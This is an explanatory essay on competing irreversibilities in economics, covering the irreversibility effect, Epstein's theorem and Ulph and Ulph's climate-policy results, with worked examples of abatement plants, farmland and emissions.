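# Competing irreversibilities and when expected learning favors acting sooner

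## Why expecting to learn can favor either waiting or acting

A government may have to decide whether to dam a canyon, clear a forest or limit a pollutant before it knows what the canyon, the forest or cleaner air is worth. If it expects to know more in ten years, it has a good reason to wait as long as waiting keeps its options open, but often waiting closes some of them. Greenhouse gases accumulate while a government delays building cleaner power stations, and they stay in the air for a long time. Yet a government that builds at once may end up with expensive power stations that it doesn't need and cannot sell. The study of competing irreversibilities is about how to weigh the lasting harm from waiting against the lasting harm from acting when better information is expected. Economists first worked on this problem for land use and later for climate policy. It also arises with advanced AI,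 where releasing a dangerous system and holding back a useful one can each cause a permanent loss.

### Terms

A decision is irreversible when reversing it would be very costly, for example because it limits what the decision-maker can choose later. In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr take this definition from the French economist Claude Henry. It makes irreversibility a matter of degree. Sunk capital is equipment whose cost the owner cannot recover after building it. A standard example is the scrubbers that strip sulfur from a power station's exhaust. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, points out that a stream of spending can also be sunk, as when a utility that has committed to low-sulfur coal keeps paying the higher price.

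Equipment of this kind is used for abatement, which means reducing emissions below what they would otherwise be. A stock pollutant, such as the pesticide DDT or a greenhouse gas, is one whose harm depends on the accumulated amount and not only on this year's emissions.

Expected learning is information that a decision-maker anticipates today and will receive before a later decision. It differs from uncertainty, though people often confuse the two. Suppose two governments are equally unsure how harmful a chemical is, but only one has a research program, due to report in ten years. Only that government has a reason to shape today's policy around a future answer.

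Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compared pairs of decision problems that start from identical uncertainty and differ only in how much the person can expect to learn before the second decision. He found no general relationship between how learning sooner and being less unsure from the start affect the first decision, even though both make a risk-averse person better off. Lange and Treich (2008), in *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy*, conclude similarly that uncertainty generally lowers welfare and learning always raises it, but neither is by itself an argument for emitting more or less today. An argument for waiting or for acting therefore needs more than the premise that we know too little.

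Future information can change today's choice only if the planner expects to receive it. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes one planner who fixes policy for all periods at the outset and another who revises it whenever news arrives but never plans on receiving any. Both make the same first-period choice.

### The original irreversibility effect

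The irreversibility effect is the tendency of expected learning to discourage choices now that would narrow later options. Two papers introduced it in the same year. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of a natural area, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a motorway around Paris that would run through public forest. Both papers conclude that a planner who replaces unknown future benefits with their expected values and then compares totals will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner is not risk-averse. Later news about the forest's value is useful only if the planner has kept the forest and can still choose whether to pave it. Expecting such news therefore raises the value of keeping the forest but does not change the value of paving it. Arrow and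 Fisher called the term missing from the ordinary calculation "quasi-option value".

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a proof that relies mainly on the following reasoning. A planner who will learn nothing gets the average benefit of preserving or the average benefit of developing, whichever is larger. A planner who will learn can pick the better use in each case, and so gets the average of the larger benefits. This is never less than the larger of the two averages. The result requires that the choice be all or nothing, full development or none, and that the learning not depend on the development. The second condition seems reasonable for a wild species, because its medicinal value is discovered through research and not by clearing its habitat.

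Fisher and Hanemann also quantify the effect in an example they describe as partly hypothetical. A deliberate search had found a perennial form of teosinte, a wild grass and the closest relative of corn, in a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco. Breeders might use it to produce a perennial corn, but only if the land stays wild. Fisher and Hanemann gave preservation a one-in-four chance of any benefit, up to $6.82 billion a year, and development a nine-in-ten chance, up to $7 billion. The expected future benefits came to $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development, about four times as much. A planner who ignored learning would therefore develop as soon as development had any advantage in the present. Even so, allowing for learning gives preservation an option value of $0.328 billion, and development today has to beat preservation today by at least that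 much.

### Two things that nobody can undo

In the forest and the teosinte field, only one choice is irreversible. Saphores and Carr credit the economist Charles Kolstad with observing that a stock pollutant involves two irreversibilities. The damage from a slowly decaying pollutant lasts a long time, and society cannot recover most of what it spends on abatement equipment. Kolstad's climate models include both in one calculation.

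Pindyck describes sunk costs and lasting damage as working in opposite directions. Sunk costs give a government a reason to wait until it knows more, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which leaves this reason out, leans too far toward adopting the policy. Lasting damage gives early adoption what he calls a "sunk benefit", and an analysis that leaves this out leans too far against the policy. An official who knows only the forest example will conclude that expecting to learn means waiting. For a pollutant, the official first has to ask what waiting would preserve.

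### An example: build the plant now, or wait?

Suppose a government suspects that a stock pollutant is harmful. The pollutant will cause damage *D* with probability *p* and no damage otherwise. An abatement plant costs *K* and prevents all the damage if the government builds it now. If the government waits one period, research will settle whether the pollutant is harmful, but pollution in the meantime will have made a share λ (lambda) of *D* unavoidable. If the government builds now and research then shows that the pollutant is harmless, the government can recover a share σ (sigma) of *K* by selling or converting the plant. Without that finding, it recovers nothing.

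The two shares measure the two irreversibilities. A high λ means that delay is hard to undo, and a low σ means that the plant is. To keep attitudes to risk out of the matter, let the government care only about expected value, ignore discounting, and count never building as zero. With research on the way, building now is worth

*pD* − *K* + (1 − *p*)σ*K*.

The government expects to prevent *pD* of damage, pays *K*, and gets part of it back if the plant proves unneeded. Waiting is worth

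*p* × [(1 − λ)*D* − *K*], or zero if that is negative.

A government that waits builds only if the damage is real. By then it can prevent just the share 1 − λ, and if this no longer covers the cost of the plant it does not build at all. As long as building later still pays, subtracting the value of waiting from the value of building shows that building now wins when

*p*λ*D* > (1 − *p*)(1 − σ)*K*.

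The left side is the expected irreversible damage from delay, and the right side is the expected loss on a plant that turns out to be unnecessary. The cost of the plant in the bad case does not appear because the government would pay it whether it built now or later.

With *p* = 0.5 and *D* = 20, the expected damage is 10. In the first case, the plant costs 8 and has no resale value (σ = 0), and delay locks in a fifth of the damage (λ = 0.2). If no research is coming, building now is worth 10 − 8 = 2, which beats doing nothing. If research is coming, building now is still worth 2, because the government can't recover any of the plant's cost after good news. Waiting is worth 0.5 × (16 − 8) = 4, because the government then builds only after bad news. A government that would have built without research should therefore wait for it, as in the forest example, with the plant in place of the motorway.

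Now suppose the plant costs 12, half of which is recoverable (σ = 0.5), and delay locks in half the damage (λ = 0.5). If no information is coming, building is worth 10 − 12 = −2, so the government does not build. If research is coming, building now is worth 10 − 12 + 3 = 1, where the 3 is the value of an even chance of recovering 6 if the research finds no harm. Waiting is worth zero, because even if the research confirms the harm, a late plant would cost 12 and prevent only 10 of damage. (The short inequality does not apply here, because it assumes that building later is worthwhile, so we compare 1 with zero directly.) The prospect of research therefore changes the government's decision from not building to building at once, because it can recover part of the plant's cost but cannot reverse the damage that delay locks in.

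| Expected value | Plant costing 8 (λ = 0.2, σ = 0) | Plant costing 12 (λ = 0.5, σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Build now, no information coming | 2 | −2 |
| Do not build, no information coming | 0 | 0 |
| Build now, information coming | 2 | 1 |
| Wait, information coming | 4 | 0 |

The plant example also shows that uncertainty and learning have different effects. If the plant still costs 8, but the expected damage of 10 comes from a one-in-four chance of 40 instead of an even chance of 20, building without research is still worth 2. With research, the value of waiting rises from 4 to 6. For a risk-neutral government, the extra uncertainty matters only because research will resolve it. Pindyck makes the general point that both the cost and the benefit of committing early grow with the present uncertainty and with how quickly it will be resolved.

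### Who can use the answer

For the plant costing 8, only a government that has waited can act on the research, so the finding is worth 4 to it (its position improves from 0 to 4) and nothing to a government that has built. For the plant costing 12, only a government that has built can act on the research, so the finding is worth 3 to it (from −2 to 1) and nothing to a government that has waited.

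Fisher and Hanemann's 1986 paper gives the general form of this comparison. It considers whether to build a treatment plant for a polluted lake, where the irreversible step is failing to build it, "the sin of omission rather than commission". To correct a calculation that ignores learning, they take the value of later information to an authority that controls pollution now and subtract its value to one that does not. Neither value can be negative, but the difference can be positive or negative. In the forest example, one of the two values is zero by construction because a planner who has paved the forest has no decision left to make, so the original effect can only favor waiting.

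Permanent damage from delay can make building now the better choice even when expected learning favors waiting. Suppose the plant costs 8 and still has no resale value, but delay locks in half the damage instead of a fifth. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × (10 − 8) = 1 and building is still worth 2, so the government should build now. Learning adds 1 to the value of waiting and nothing to the value of building, but the damage from delay outweighs that gain. A high λ reduces the value of a late answer to a government that waited. For learning to favor building, the government must also be able to act on good news after it has built, which requires σ to be above zero.

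Whether anyone can undo a choice depends on prices and values as well as on physics. Fisher and Hanemann call a period critical if an authority that fails to control pollution then would never find it worthwhile to do so later, whatever it learned. In a critical period, the prospect of learning can only strengthen the case for control. The government with the plant costing 12 is in that position. It could build the plant late and still prevent half the damage, but the plant would cost more than it saved. In Fisher and Hanemann's example, an authority that permits a steel mill on a lake shore could later reverse the decision by turning the mill into a bowling alley, which does not pollute, but this option matters only if the conversion could ever be worth its cost.

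If the lake can stand one more period of pollution before the harm becomes permanent, an authority that has delayed controls can still use what it learns, so the prospect of learning may either strengthen or weaken the case for immediate control. Fisher and Hanemann suspected that information would usually be worth more to an authority that had already imposed controls, but they left the question to case studies. Their suspicion seems most likely to be right where most of the cost of control is running cost, which stops when the controls are lifted. It is wrong for the plant costing 8, because the whole cost is sunk on the day the plant opens.

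They also assumed, as the example here does, that the research goes ahead whatever the government chooses. The case for early control is weaker if continued pollution is how the government discovers the damage, and stronger if the government can discover what control involves only by trying it.

*Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility* (Viscusi, 1985) finds that the best initial investment in a policy is lower if the government may be unable to scale the policy back later, higher if it may be unable to scale it up, and could be either if it may be unable to do both. What "acting sooner" means therefore depends on which choice is harder to undo. In Henry's forest example, it means pouring concrete, and expected learning counts against it. In the lake example, it could mean installing the treatment plant before the fish die or, to the official who must pay for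 the plant, spending money that can't be recovered.

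## Epstein's test for the direction of the effect

The government in the plant example had only two choices, so comparing their values showed which one the research favored. Many decisions instead involve choosing an amount, such as how many acres to pave, how many machines to order, or how much to save. In 1980, Epstein gave a general test for whether the prospect of better information raises or lowers the first amount chosen. The test applies even if nothing in the problem is irreversible.

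### The decision problem

Epstein's decision-maker first chooses an amount *x*₁ without knowing the true state of the world, *z*, such as the future price of a product. The decision-maker then receives a signal and uses Bayes' rule to revise the probability of each state. After that, the decision-maker makes a second choice, *x*₂, from a range that may depend on *x*₁. Finally, the decision-maker learns the true state and receives the payoff *U*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *z*), which covers all the periods.

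Let π stand for the revised beliefs, a list with one probability for each state. The value function is

*J*(*x*₁, π) = the highest expected payoff that any available *x*₂ can give under beliefs π.

The decision-maker chooses *x*₁ before seeing the signal, and so picks the value with the highest average *J* over all the messages the signal might carry. Epstein asked how the best *x*₁ changes when only the quality of the signal changes.

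### Which signal is better

Epstein took his definition of better information from the statistician David Blackwell. Of two signals about the same unknown, one is better if everyone, whatever their payoffs and options, would do at least as well with it as with the other. This definition ranks only some pairs of signals. If a farmer would rather have one weather forecast and a sailor would rather have another, neither forecast is better in Blackwell's sense, so Epstein's test does not compare them.

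Blackwell also showed that one signal is better than another exactly when every convex function of the revised beliefs has an average at least as high under the first signal as under the second. A function is convex if its graph is straight or bends upward, so the average of its values at two points is never below its value halfway between them.

Suppose a planner thinks a piece of land is equally likely to prove more valuable as farmland or as highway. A useless signal leaves the probability of farmland at 0.5. A report that is right 80% of the time moves it to 0.8 or 0.2, and a perfect report moves it to 1 or 0. The average is 0.5 in all three cases, because nobody can expect in advance to change their mind in a particular direction. But better reports spread the possible beliefs further apart, which raises the average of a convex function such as the square of the probability. That average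 is 0.25 with the useless signal, 0.34 with the 80% report and 0.5 with the perfect one. Scrambling some of a report's messages together moves the possible beliefs back toward the middle and makes the report a worse signal.

The value function *J* is itself convex in beliefs. For any fixed *x*₂, the expected payoff is a weighted sum of the probabilities, which plots as a straight line. A decision-maker who can choose *x*₂ after the signal picks the one whose line is highest at the updated beliefs. *J* is therefore the upper edge of these lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex. As a result, free information never makes such a decision-maker worse off.

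### The theorem and its proof

The first choice, *x*₁, depends on its marginal value *J*₁(*x*₁, π), which is the gain from raising *x*₁ by a small amount given beliefs π. Knowing that information is valuable is not enough to determine what to do before it arrives. Under Epstein's Theorem 1, better information raises *x*₁ or leaves it unchanged if *J*₁ is convex in beliefs. It lowers *x*₁ or leaves it unchanged if *J*₁ is concave in beliefs, meaning that its graph is straight or bends downward. If *J*₁ is neither convex nor concave, better information can raise or lower *x*₁, depending on the signals and the initial beliefs.

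The proof is short. Let *x*\* be the best first choice with the better signal. At *x*\*, a small change brings no gain on average:

average of *J*₁(*x*\*, π) over the better signal's messages = 0.

Suppose *J*₁ is convex in beliefs. By Blackwell's result, the worse signal gives it an average that is no higher:

average of *J*₁(*x*\*, π) over the worse signal's messages ≤ 0.

With the worse signal, then, *x*\* is either just right or too high. Epstein assumes that each further unit of *x*₁ adds no more than the last, so the best choice with the worse signal cannot lie above *x*\*. If *J*₁ is concave, the inequality and the conclusion both reverse. Any benefit that depends only on the first choice and the true state, such as this year's harvest, adds a linear term to *J*₁ and cannot affect the result.

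Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, present the theorem's condition as necessary and sufficient, while Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, insist that it is only sufficient. They seem to be answering different questions. Learning raises *x*₁ for every set of initial beliefs and every ranked pair of signals only if *J*₁ is convex, but it may raise *x*₁ for a particular planner expecting a particular report even if *J*₁ is not convex everywhere.

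### Choices that only narrow later options

Epstein's first case is an all-or-nothing choice, like the motorway through the forest. A better signal can raise the value of holding back but not the value of the irreversible option, so anyone who would hold back with the worse signal will also hold back with the better one. Epstein calls this result trivial to derive, but it holds for any payoffs. It covers the plant that cost 8 and had no resale value, but not the plant that cost 12, because the government could still sell that one after building it.

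In the second case, a planner has one unit of farmland and decides how much to pave for highways. Here *x*₁ is the farmland left after the first period. The planner can pave more later but can never restore a farm, so *x*₂ cannot exceed *x*₁. An extra acre of farmland kept today adds nothing to second-period value if the planner will then want to pave it, and otherwise adds the expected advantage of farmland over highway on that acre. Its marginal value is therefore the larger of zero and that expected advantage. Both are linear in beliefs, and the maximum of two linear functions is convex. By the theorem, the planner keeps at least as much farmland when expecting better information.

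Suppose the acre is worth 6 more as farmland than as highway if farmland proves valuable, and 10 less if it does not. The planner will want to keep it as farmland only if the probability that farmland is valuable ends up above 0.625.

| Signal | Probability that farmland is valuable, after the signal | Average later value of keeping the acre now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right 60% of the time | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0 |
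| Right 80% of the time | 0.8 or 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Perfect | 1 or 0 | 3 |

If a highway on the acre would bring in 2 in the first period, the planner paves it unless the perfect signal is coming. The 60% report has no effect because the planner would pave the acre whatever it showed. Epstein's general version of this point is that losing the distinction between two messages changes the first choice only if the planner would have wanted more farmland after one message and had enough after the other.

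In Epstein's third case, which has the same structure, a producer can order machines now or pay a higher price for them later, after learning more about future prices and wages, but cannot cancel an order. An extra machine ordered today saves the later price if the producer would have bought it then anyway. Otherwise it brings in only its expected profit, which is less than that price. The marginal value is concave because it is the smaller of two straight lines, so better information makes the first order smaller.

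### Choices that also change later payoffs

Spending wealth is also irreversible and limits later choices. Yet in Epstein's saving model, learning can lead a person to save less. The person divides a sum among three periods. Savings from the first period earn a known return, and savings from the second earn a risky one. A signal about the risky return arrives before the second decision. This gives the person a reason to save more at first, so that they can invest heavily if the return looks good. But the signal also makes the later periods better on average, which is a reason to spend more now.

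The result turns on relative risk aversion, which measures how strongly a person dislikes a gamble over a given share of their consumption. If it is below 1, learning raises saving. If it is above 1, learning lowers saving, and if it is exactly 1, learning makes no difference. For example, suppose a saver starts with 100, does not discount the future and earns no interest on first-period savings. Second-period savings will either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal chances. Epstein's model then gives these amounts:

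| Relative risk aversion | Saved in the first period, no learning | Saved in the first period, perfect learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 71.1 | 70.3 |

In this model, the same number sets both the person's dislike of risk and their unwillingness to let consumption vary from one period to the next. Narain and colleagues separated the two in simulations and found that the unwillingness to vary consumption, not the dislike of risk, made saving fall.

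Epstein's last case is a firm that maximizes expected profit, so attitudes to risk play no part. The firm has to order machines before it receives a signal about the price of its product, but can hire workers afterward. The direction of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labor can replace capital. Let *m* be the percentage by which output grows when the firm increases both inputs by 1%, with *m* less than 1. The prospect of learning makes the firm order fewer machines if the elasticity is above 1/(1 − *m*), and more if it is below. With *m* = 0.8, the dividing line is 5. When workers can easily do what machines do, the firm can order few machines and hire more workers if the signal points to a high price. This works less well when workers need machines to be productive, because a firm that is short of machines can then do little to take advantage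 of a high price.

In the farmland case, the first choice matters later only by limiting the second. Once the planner has chosen the second-period mix of farms and highways, the amount of farmland kept earlier has no further effect on the benefits. In the machine-ordering case, the first choice also saves a fixed price per machine, but the amount saved is the same whatever the producer learns. The saving and hiring cases differ because wealth and machines change how much each later choice is worth, by an amount that depends on the news. Greenhouse gas emissions do this too, since they add to later damage whatever a government then decides.

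### When more room is worth less

Freixas and Laffont (1984), in *On the Irreversibility Effect*, studied problems like the farmland one, where benefits add up over time and the first choice sets an upper limit on the second. According to Narain and colleagues, Freixas and Laffont relaxed Epstein's assumption that each further unit of *x*₁ adds no more than the last, requiring only that total value have a single peak as *x*₁ increases. Each further unit can then add more than the last for a while before adding less.

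They also built an example with several peaks in which the irreversibility effect fails. It has two equally likely states. The second-period benefit rises steadily with *x*₂ in one and rises and falls in waves in the other. The best limit is about 8.9 if the planner will learn nothing and about 7.9 if the planner will learn everything, so learning leads the planner to keep less room. A planner who learns nothing uses all the available room in both states, and near these values a little more room helps in the wavy state by carrying *x*₂ out of a dip. A planner who learns that the wavy state is the true one stops at the top of the first wave and has no use for the extra room.

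The irreversibility effect can fail when benefits rise and fall in waves, but few practical decisions have such benefits. When Narain and colleagues replaced the later waves with a steadily rising line, the effect returned even though total value still had more than one peak, so a single peak is not necessary. They report that in this kind of problem the effect holds where information is worth more to a planner who has kept more options open. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, published by the research institute Resources for the Future, likewise finds that the effect holds if the value of information increases with flexibility.

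### What counts as flexible

Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, gave a precise meaning to the idea that expected learning favors flexibility. One position is more flexible than another if, in every state and for any given cost, a person can reach from it every later position they could reach from the other, and perhaps more. They then related the value of flexibility to how much information a person expects to receive. Their approach also extends Epstein's test to problems where the marginal value is not well defined at every point. They noted that people who are less confident in their initial beliefs revise them more on the same evidence, so lower confidence can work like expecting a better signal.

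For the firm that orders machines and then hires workers, their definition doesn't determine whether more or fewer machines give more flexibility, because the firm can hire as many workers as it likes however many machines it has. Narain and colleagues therefore measured flexibility by the range of output the firm can produce. On this measure, fewer machines give more flexibility when the elasticity of substitution is above 1/(1 − *m*), and more machines do when it is below. The effect of learning changes direction at the same value, so they conclude that the irreversibility effect holds here after all. This is a fair defense of the principle, but a manager who hears that learning favors flexibility must still work out the elasticity to know whether to order more or fewer machines.

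Having more options also does not always make information more valuable. Suppose a person can bet on either of two equally likely states, and a correct bet pays 10. Perfect information raises the expected payoff from 5 to 10, so it is worth 5. If the person can also choose a safe payment of 8, information raises the expected payoff from 8 to 10, so it is worth only 2. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Flexibility and Information*, shows that a new option makes information more valuable only if the option is never better than the existing ones or is a partial substitute for at most one of them. In the example, the safe payment is a substitute for both bets.

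Salanié and Treich go further and question whether flexibility is the right word. Where they can determine the direction of the effect, they find that learning favors first choices that increase the loss from later mistakes. A decision-maker who expects to be well informed expects to make fewer mistakes and so can accept higher stakes. For instance, a firm with many machines loses more than a small firm if it hires for the wrong price, but a good forecast makes that mistake less likely. Such a choice looks less flexible in Jones and Ostroy's sense, because adjusting badly afterward leads to a larger loss.

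### Hard limits and gradual costs

Epstein's test can be hard to use because it concerns *J*, and finding *J* requires solving the second-period problem first. Salanié and Treich replaced it with a test on the payoff *U* itself. They asked when learning pushes the first choice in the same direction regardless of the initial beliefs and the signals compared. This requires a way of describing the second choice so that its best value depends on beliefs but not on *x*₁.

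A firm meets this requirement if it buys machines, learns about demand, and then buys more or sells some at a single price. If we describe its second choice as the final number of machines, the best number is the same however many it bought at first, so learning has no effect on the first purchase. If the firm can buy more machines later but can't sell any, that restriction causes learning to make the first purchase smaller, as in the original irreversibility effect.

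A ban on replanting is an extreme assumption because it makes adjustment free in one direction and infinitely costly in the other. Salanié and Treich replaced the ban with gradually rising costs in a version of Arrow and Fisher's forest model. The effect of learning then depended on the third derivatives of the costs, which describe how fast their curvature changes. If the costs are quadratic, their formula implies that learning has no effect on how much forest to cut at first. The marginal value of keeping forest is then a straight line, whereas a hard limit makes it convex by adding a kink where the limit starts to bind.

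The same thing happens in Jones and Ostroy's explanation of why investors hold money. They argued that an investor who expects news will want liquid assets. This result comes from the model's limits on how much of each of the other assets an investor can own. Salanié and Treich show that transaction costs that depend only on the size of a trade do not produce it, however high they are.

Salanié and Treich's requirement holds whenever the payoff is a linear function of the unknown, as it is in many textbook models. Most other payoffs do not meet it. Salanié and Treich conclude that "ambiguity is the rule" and advise caution in choosing formulas for simulations. A modeler who picks quadratic costs for convenience may be fixing the effect of learning, whatever the data.

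## Why accumulating emissions escape the simple rule

In the 1990s, many government advisers on climate change believed that the prospect of learning more about climate damage was a reason to cut emissions more in the meantime. They applied the irreversibility effect to the atmosphere as it had been applied to the forest. Ulph and Ulph disputed this belief in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997).

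Emitting greenhouse gases is partly like paving a forest, because it leaves a stock that a later government can't quickly remove and so narrows that government's options. But the emissions also add directly to later damage, and the two effects can have opposite implications for how much to emit today.

### Emissions over two periods

Suppose a government chooses emissions *x*₁ now and *x*₂ later. Between the two choices it may learn θ (theta), the severity of the damage. A simple model with these features has the payoff

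*B*₁(*x*₁) + *B*₂(*x*₂) − θ*D*(*kx*₁ + *x*₂), with *x*₂ at least zero.

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of emitting, or equivalently the abatement costs that the government avoids. *D* is the damage from the accumulated stock, and *k* is the share of today's emissions still in the air in the second period. The condition on *x*₂ represents the irreversibility. A government that regrets its earlier emissions can stop adding to the stock but can't take anything out, so the later stock can't fall below *kx*₁.

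*Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (De Lara, 2009) places Ulph and Ulph's model among those in which the payoff is a linear function of the unknown. A government with such a payoff is neutral toward risk and needs only the expected severity, *e*, from the news. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) studies a risk-averse government facing a similar choice.

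### Why Epstein's theorem gives no answer

Epstein's theorem needs the marginal value of the first choice, *J*₁, to be either convex or concave in beliefs. In this model it is

*J*₁ = *B*₁′(*x*₁) − *k* × *e* × *D*′(*kx*₁ + *x*₂),

which is the benefit of one more unit of emissions today minus the expected damage from whatever part of it remains.

Suppose that the first unit of later emissions is worth *b* and each further unit is worth 1 less, and that *D* is half the square of the stock. As long as the government still emits something in the second period, one more unit of stock causes expected damage of

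*e*(*b* + *kx*₁)/(1 + *e*).

This rises with *e*, but more and more slowly, because the government responds to worse news by emitting less, and an extra unit does less harm when the stock is smaller. Once *e* reaches *b*/(*kx*₁), the government has stopped emitting and cannot respond further. One more unit of stock then causes expected damage of *ekx*₁, which rises with *e* at a constant and steeper rate.

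Since *J*₁ subtracts this damage, its graph is convex up to the point where emissions reach zero and has a downward kink there. *J*₁ is therefore neither convex nor concave overall, so neither of Epstein's conditions holds. Ulph and Ulph found that even the simplest model of global warming has this problem. De Lara gives a general reason to expect it. Epstein's method compares the best later payoffs after two different first choices. Each of these payoffs is convex in beliefs, but the difference between two convex functions need not be convex.

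Failing Epstein's test doesn't prove that the irreversibility effect is absent. Narain and colleagues argue that actual violations of the effect are special cases that probably matter little in practice. Their claim is hard to accept because the effect can fail in the emissions model with ordinary quadratic benefits and damage.

### When the zero limit decides the matter

Ulph and Ulph derived their own sufficient condition for expected learning to lower emissions. In the model above, the condition holds if the zero limit would bind without learning. That is, a government expecting no news would plan to emit nothing in the second period, and would emit less than nothing if it could.

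For such a government, bad news changes nothing, since emissions are already at zero. Good news leads it to start emitting again, which adds to the stock left from the first period. Because damage rises faster as the stock grows, each unit left from the first period then does more harm than it would have without the news. The prospect of learning therefore raises the expected damage from emitting today, so the government emits less.

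If the limit is far away, learning has the opposite effect in the quadratic example. A government that will learn can cut its later emissions sharply after bad news, which reduces the harm from today's emissions when that harm would be greatest. It therefore has reason to emit more now.

In the table below, severity is either 0.5 or 2, with equal probability. The first unit of emissions today is worth 10 and each further unit is worth 1 less, so the government would emit 10 units if emissions were harmless. None of the stock decays (*k* = 1), and there is no discounting. Only *b*, the value of the first unit of later emissions, differs between the rows. A low *b* could mean that clean energy will be cheap later.

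| Value of first later unit (*b*) | Emissions today, no learning | Emissions today, perfect learning | Later emissions, no learning | Later emissions after good news | Later emissions after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.86 | 3.33 | 2.86 | 5.56 | 1.11 |
| 7 | 3.93 | 4.08 | 0.93 | 3.31 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.29 | 4.15 | 0.29 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.44 | 4.23 | 0 | 1.92 | 0 |

When *b* is 10, the limit never binds and learning raises today's emissions. When *b* is 5, the limit binds even without learning, and learning lowers them. When *b* is 7 or 6, the limit binds only after bad news, yet learning raises emissions at 7 and lowers them at 6, with the change at about 6.5. The direction of the effect therefore depends not just on whether a government might one day want to emit less than nothing, but on how likely that is and how much it would then want to remove.

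In the working-paper version of the article, Ulph and Ulph also added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an empirical model of global warming by the economist David Maddison. For most parameter values, the prospect of better information about damage lowered the best level of current abatement. This is evidence against treating the irreversibility effect as a general rule for climate policy. It is weaker evidence about what learning implies for actual policy, because the parameter values that produced this result may not be the most likely ones.

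The result also depends on how close the best policy comes to zero emissions. That limit seems closer now that many governments plan to reach net zero around mid-century. If the best plan without further learning already ends at zero emissions, and going below zero would be better still, the government in Ulph and Ulph's model should emit less when it expects to learn more.

### Two meanings of irreversible pollution

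*Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* (Pommeret and Prieur, 2009) distinguishes two ways economists have used the term "environmental irreversibility." The first is a property of the pollutant, whose stock doesn't decay or stops decaying once it has passed a certain level. Pindyck models this by setting the natural rate of decay to zero. The second is a restriction on the later decision, which can't take emissions below zero. Ulph and Ulph use this meaning, as does Kolstad.

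The stock in the table never decays, so every row is fully irreversible in the first sense. Learning nevertheless raises emissions in two rows and lowers them in the other two. If half of the stock decays between the periods and *b* is 10, the government emits 6.34 today without learning and 6.67 with it, compared with 2.86 and 3.33 when nothing decays. In this comparison, a pollutant's long life is a strong reason to emit less whether or not the government expects to learn. Learning raises emissions in both cases because the zero limit doesn't bind in either.

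The two meanings are still connected. If most of the stock decays by itself, a government will rarely wish it could remove some, so the zero limit will rarely matter. Persistence makes the limit more likely to bind, though it may not be enough on its own.

This distinction helps explain why published models disagree. Pommeret and Prieur report that permanent damage creates no option value in Pindyck's model, and that the zero limit never binds in Kolstad's simulations, which favor higher emissions. Their own model imposes the zero limit and lets the severity of damage drift randomly over time. The limit then creates an option value, because a government that holds back now can still pollute later. This option value lowers the best level of pollution, and lowers it further when future severity is more uncertain.

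Their model also assumes that every unit of emissions brings the same benefit, however many the government has already emitted, and this seems to matter a great deal. If emissions could go below zero at that same constant price, a government could correct any earlier mistake, as a firm does when it buys and sells machines at a single price, and learning would not affect its first choice. Under this assumption, learning affects today's emissions only through the zero limit, which favors caution. In the quadratic example, where each further unit is worth less, learning also has an effect that favors emitting, so the limit leads to caution only if it outweighs that effect.

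### Carbon removal would loosen the limit

Machines or forests that take carbon dioxide out of the air would let net emissions go below zero. In the model, a cost of going below zero replaces the fixed limit. In the last row of the table, *b* is 5 and learning lowers today's emissions from 4.44 to 4.23. If removing the first unit costs 5 and each further unit costs 1 more, the government emits 4.64 today when it expects no news and 5.00 when it expects to learn the severity. After bad news it removes 1.67 units. The option of removal raises today's emissions in both cases, and learning now raises them instead of lowering them.

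Removal has this effect only if it is cheap enough. In the last row, one more unit of stock causes 8.46 of damage after bad news. If the first unit of removal costs more than that, no government would pay for it, so the limit binds as before and the case for early caution is unchanged. Removal that is cheap only in small amounts weakens that case a little.

In comments published by the Science Media Centre, the Oxford climate scientist Myles Allen estimated that lowering global temperatures by 2.5°C within 100 years would require removing more than 6 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That averages more than 60 billion tonnes a year, while the world now emits roughly 40 billion. Removing much less could correct a small overshoot, but the zero limit would still matter to a government that might learn that damage is severe.

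A RealClimate (2009) article explains that about 10–30% of a release of carbon dioxide stays in the air after the rest has spread through the ocean and the other fast parts of the carbon cycle. If people remove carbon dioxide from the air, the ocean releases some back into it, so removing a tonne lowers the amount in the air by less than a tonne.

Lowering the stock also doesn't reverse all the damage, although the model assumes that it does. Jeltsch-Thömmes (2020) describes simulations in which carbon dioxide concentrations rise and then fall. Sea level and the heat stored in the ocean show strong hysteresis, meaning they do not retrace their earlier path as concentrations fall. The effect is larger when concentrations peak higher. Removal can thus loosen the restriction on later emissions while leaving some of the harm permanent, so a government that relied on it to correct a mistake would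 recover only part of what it had lost.

### The result in the press

Times Higher Education reported that, according to the paper, cutting carbon dioxide emissions would damage the economy and increasing them might even be beneficial. Alistair Ulph supported this reading. He told the magazine that nobody really knew whether global warming was real, that governments had to allow for learning more, and that future preventive measures would cost less than people then thought.

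The theorem compares the best policy when information is coming with the best policy when it is not, and both may involve deep cuts, so it doesn't support a conclusion this strong. In the first row of the table, where learning most favors emitting, the government cuts today's emissions from 10 to 2.86 (about 71%) if it expects no news and to 3.33 (about 67%) if it does. Ulph and Ulph had good grounds for rejecting one argument for extra abatement, but the case for abatement itself rests on expected damage and cost.

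Doubting whether warming was real is different from expecting to learn whether it was. In the model, a government certain that severity was 1.25, the average, would choose the same 2.86 as an unsure government that did not expect to learn more.

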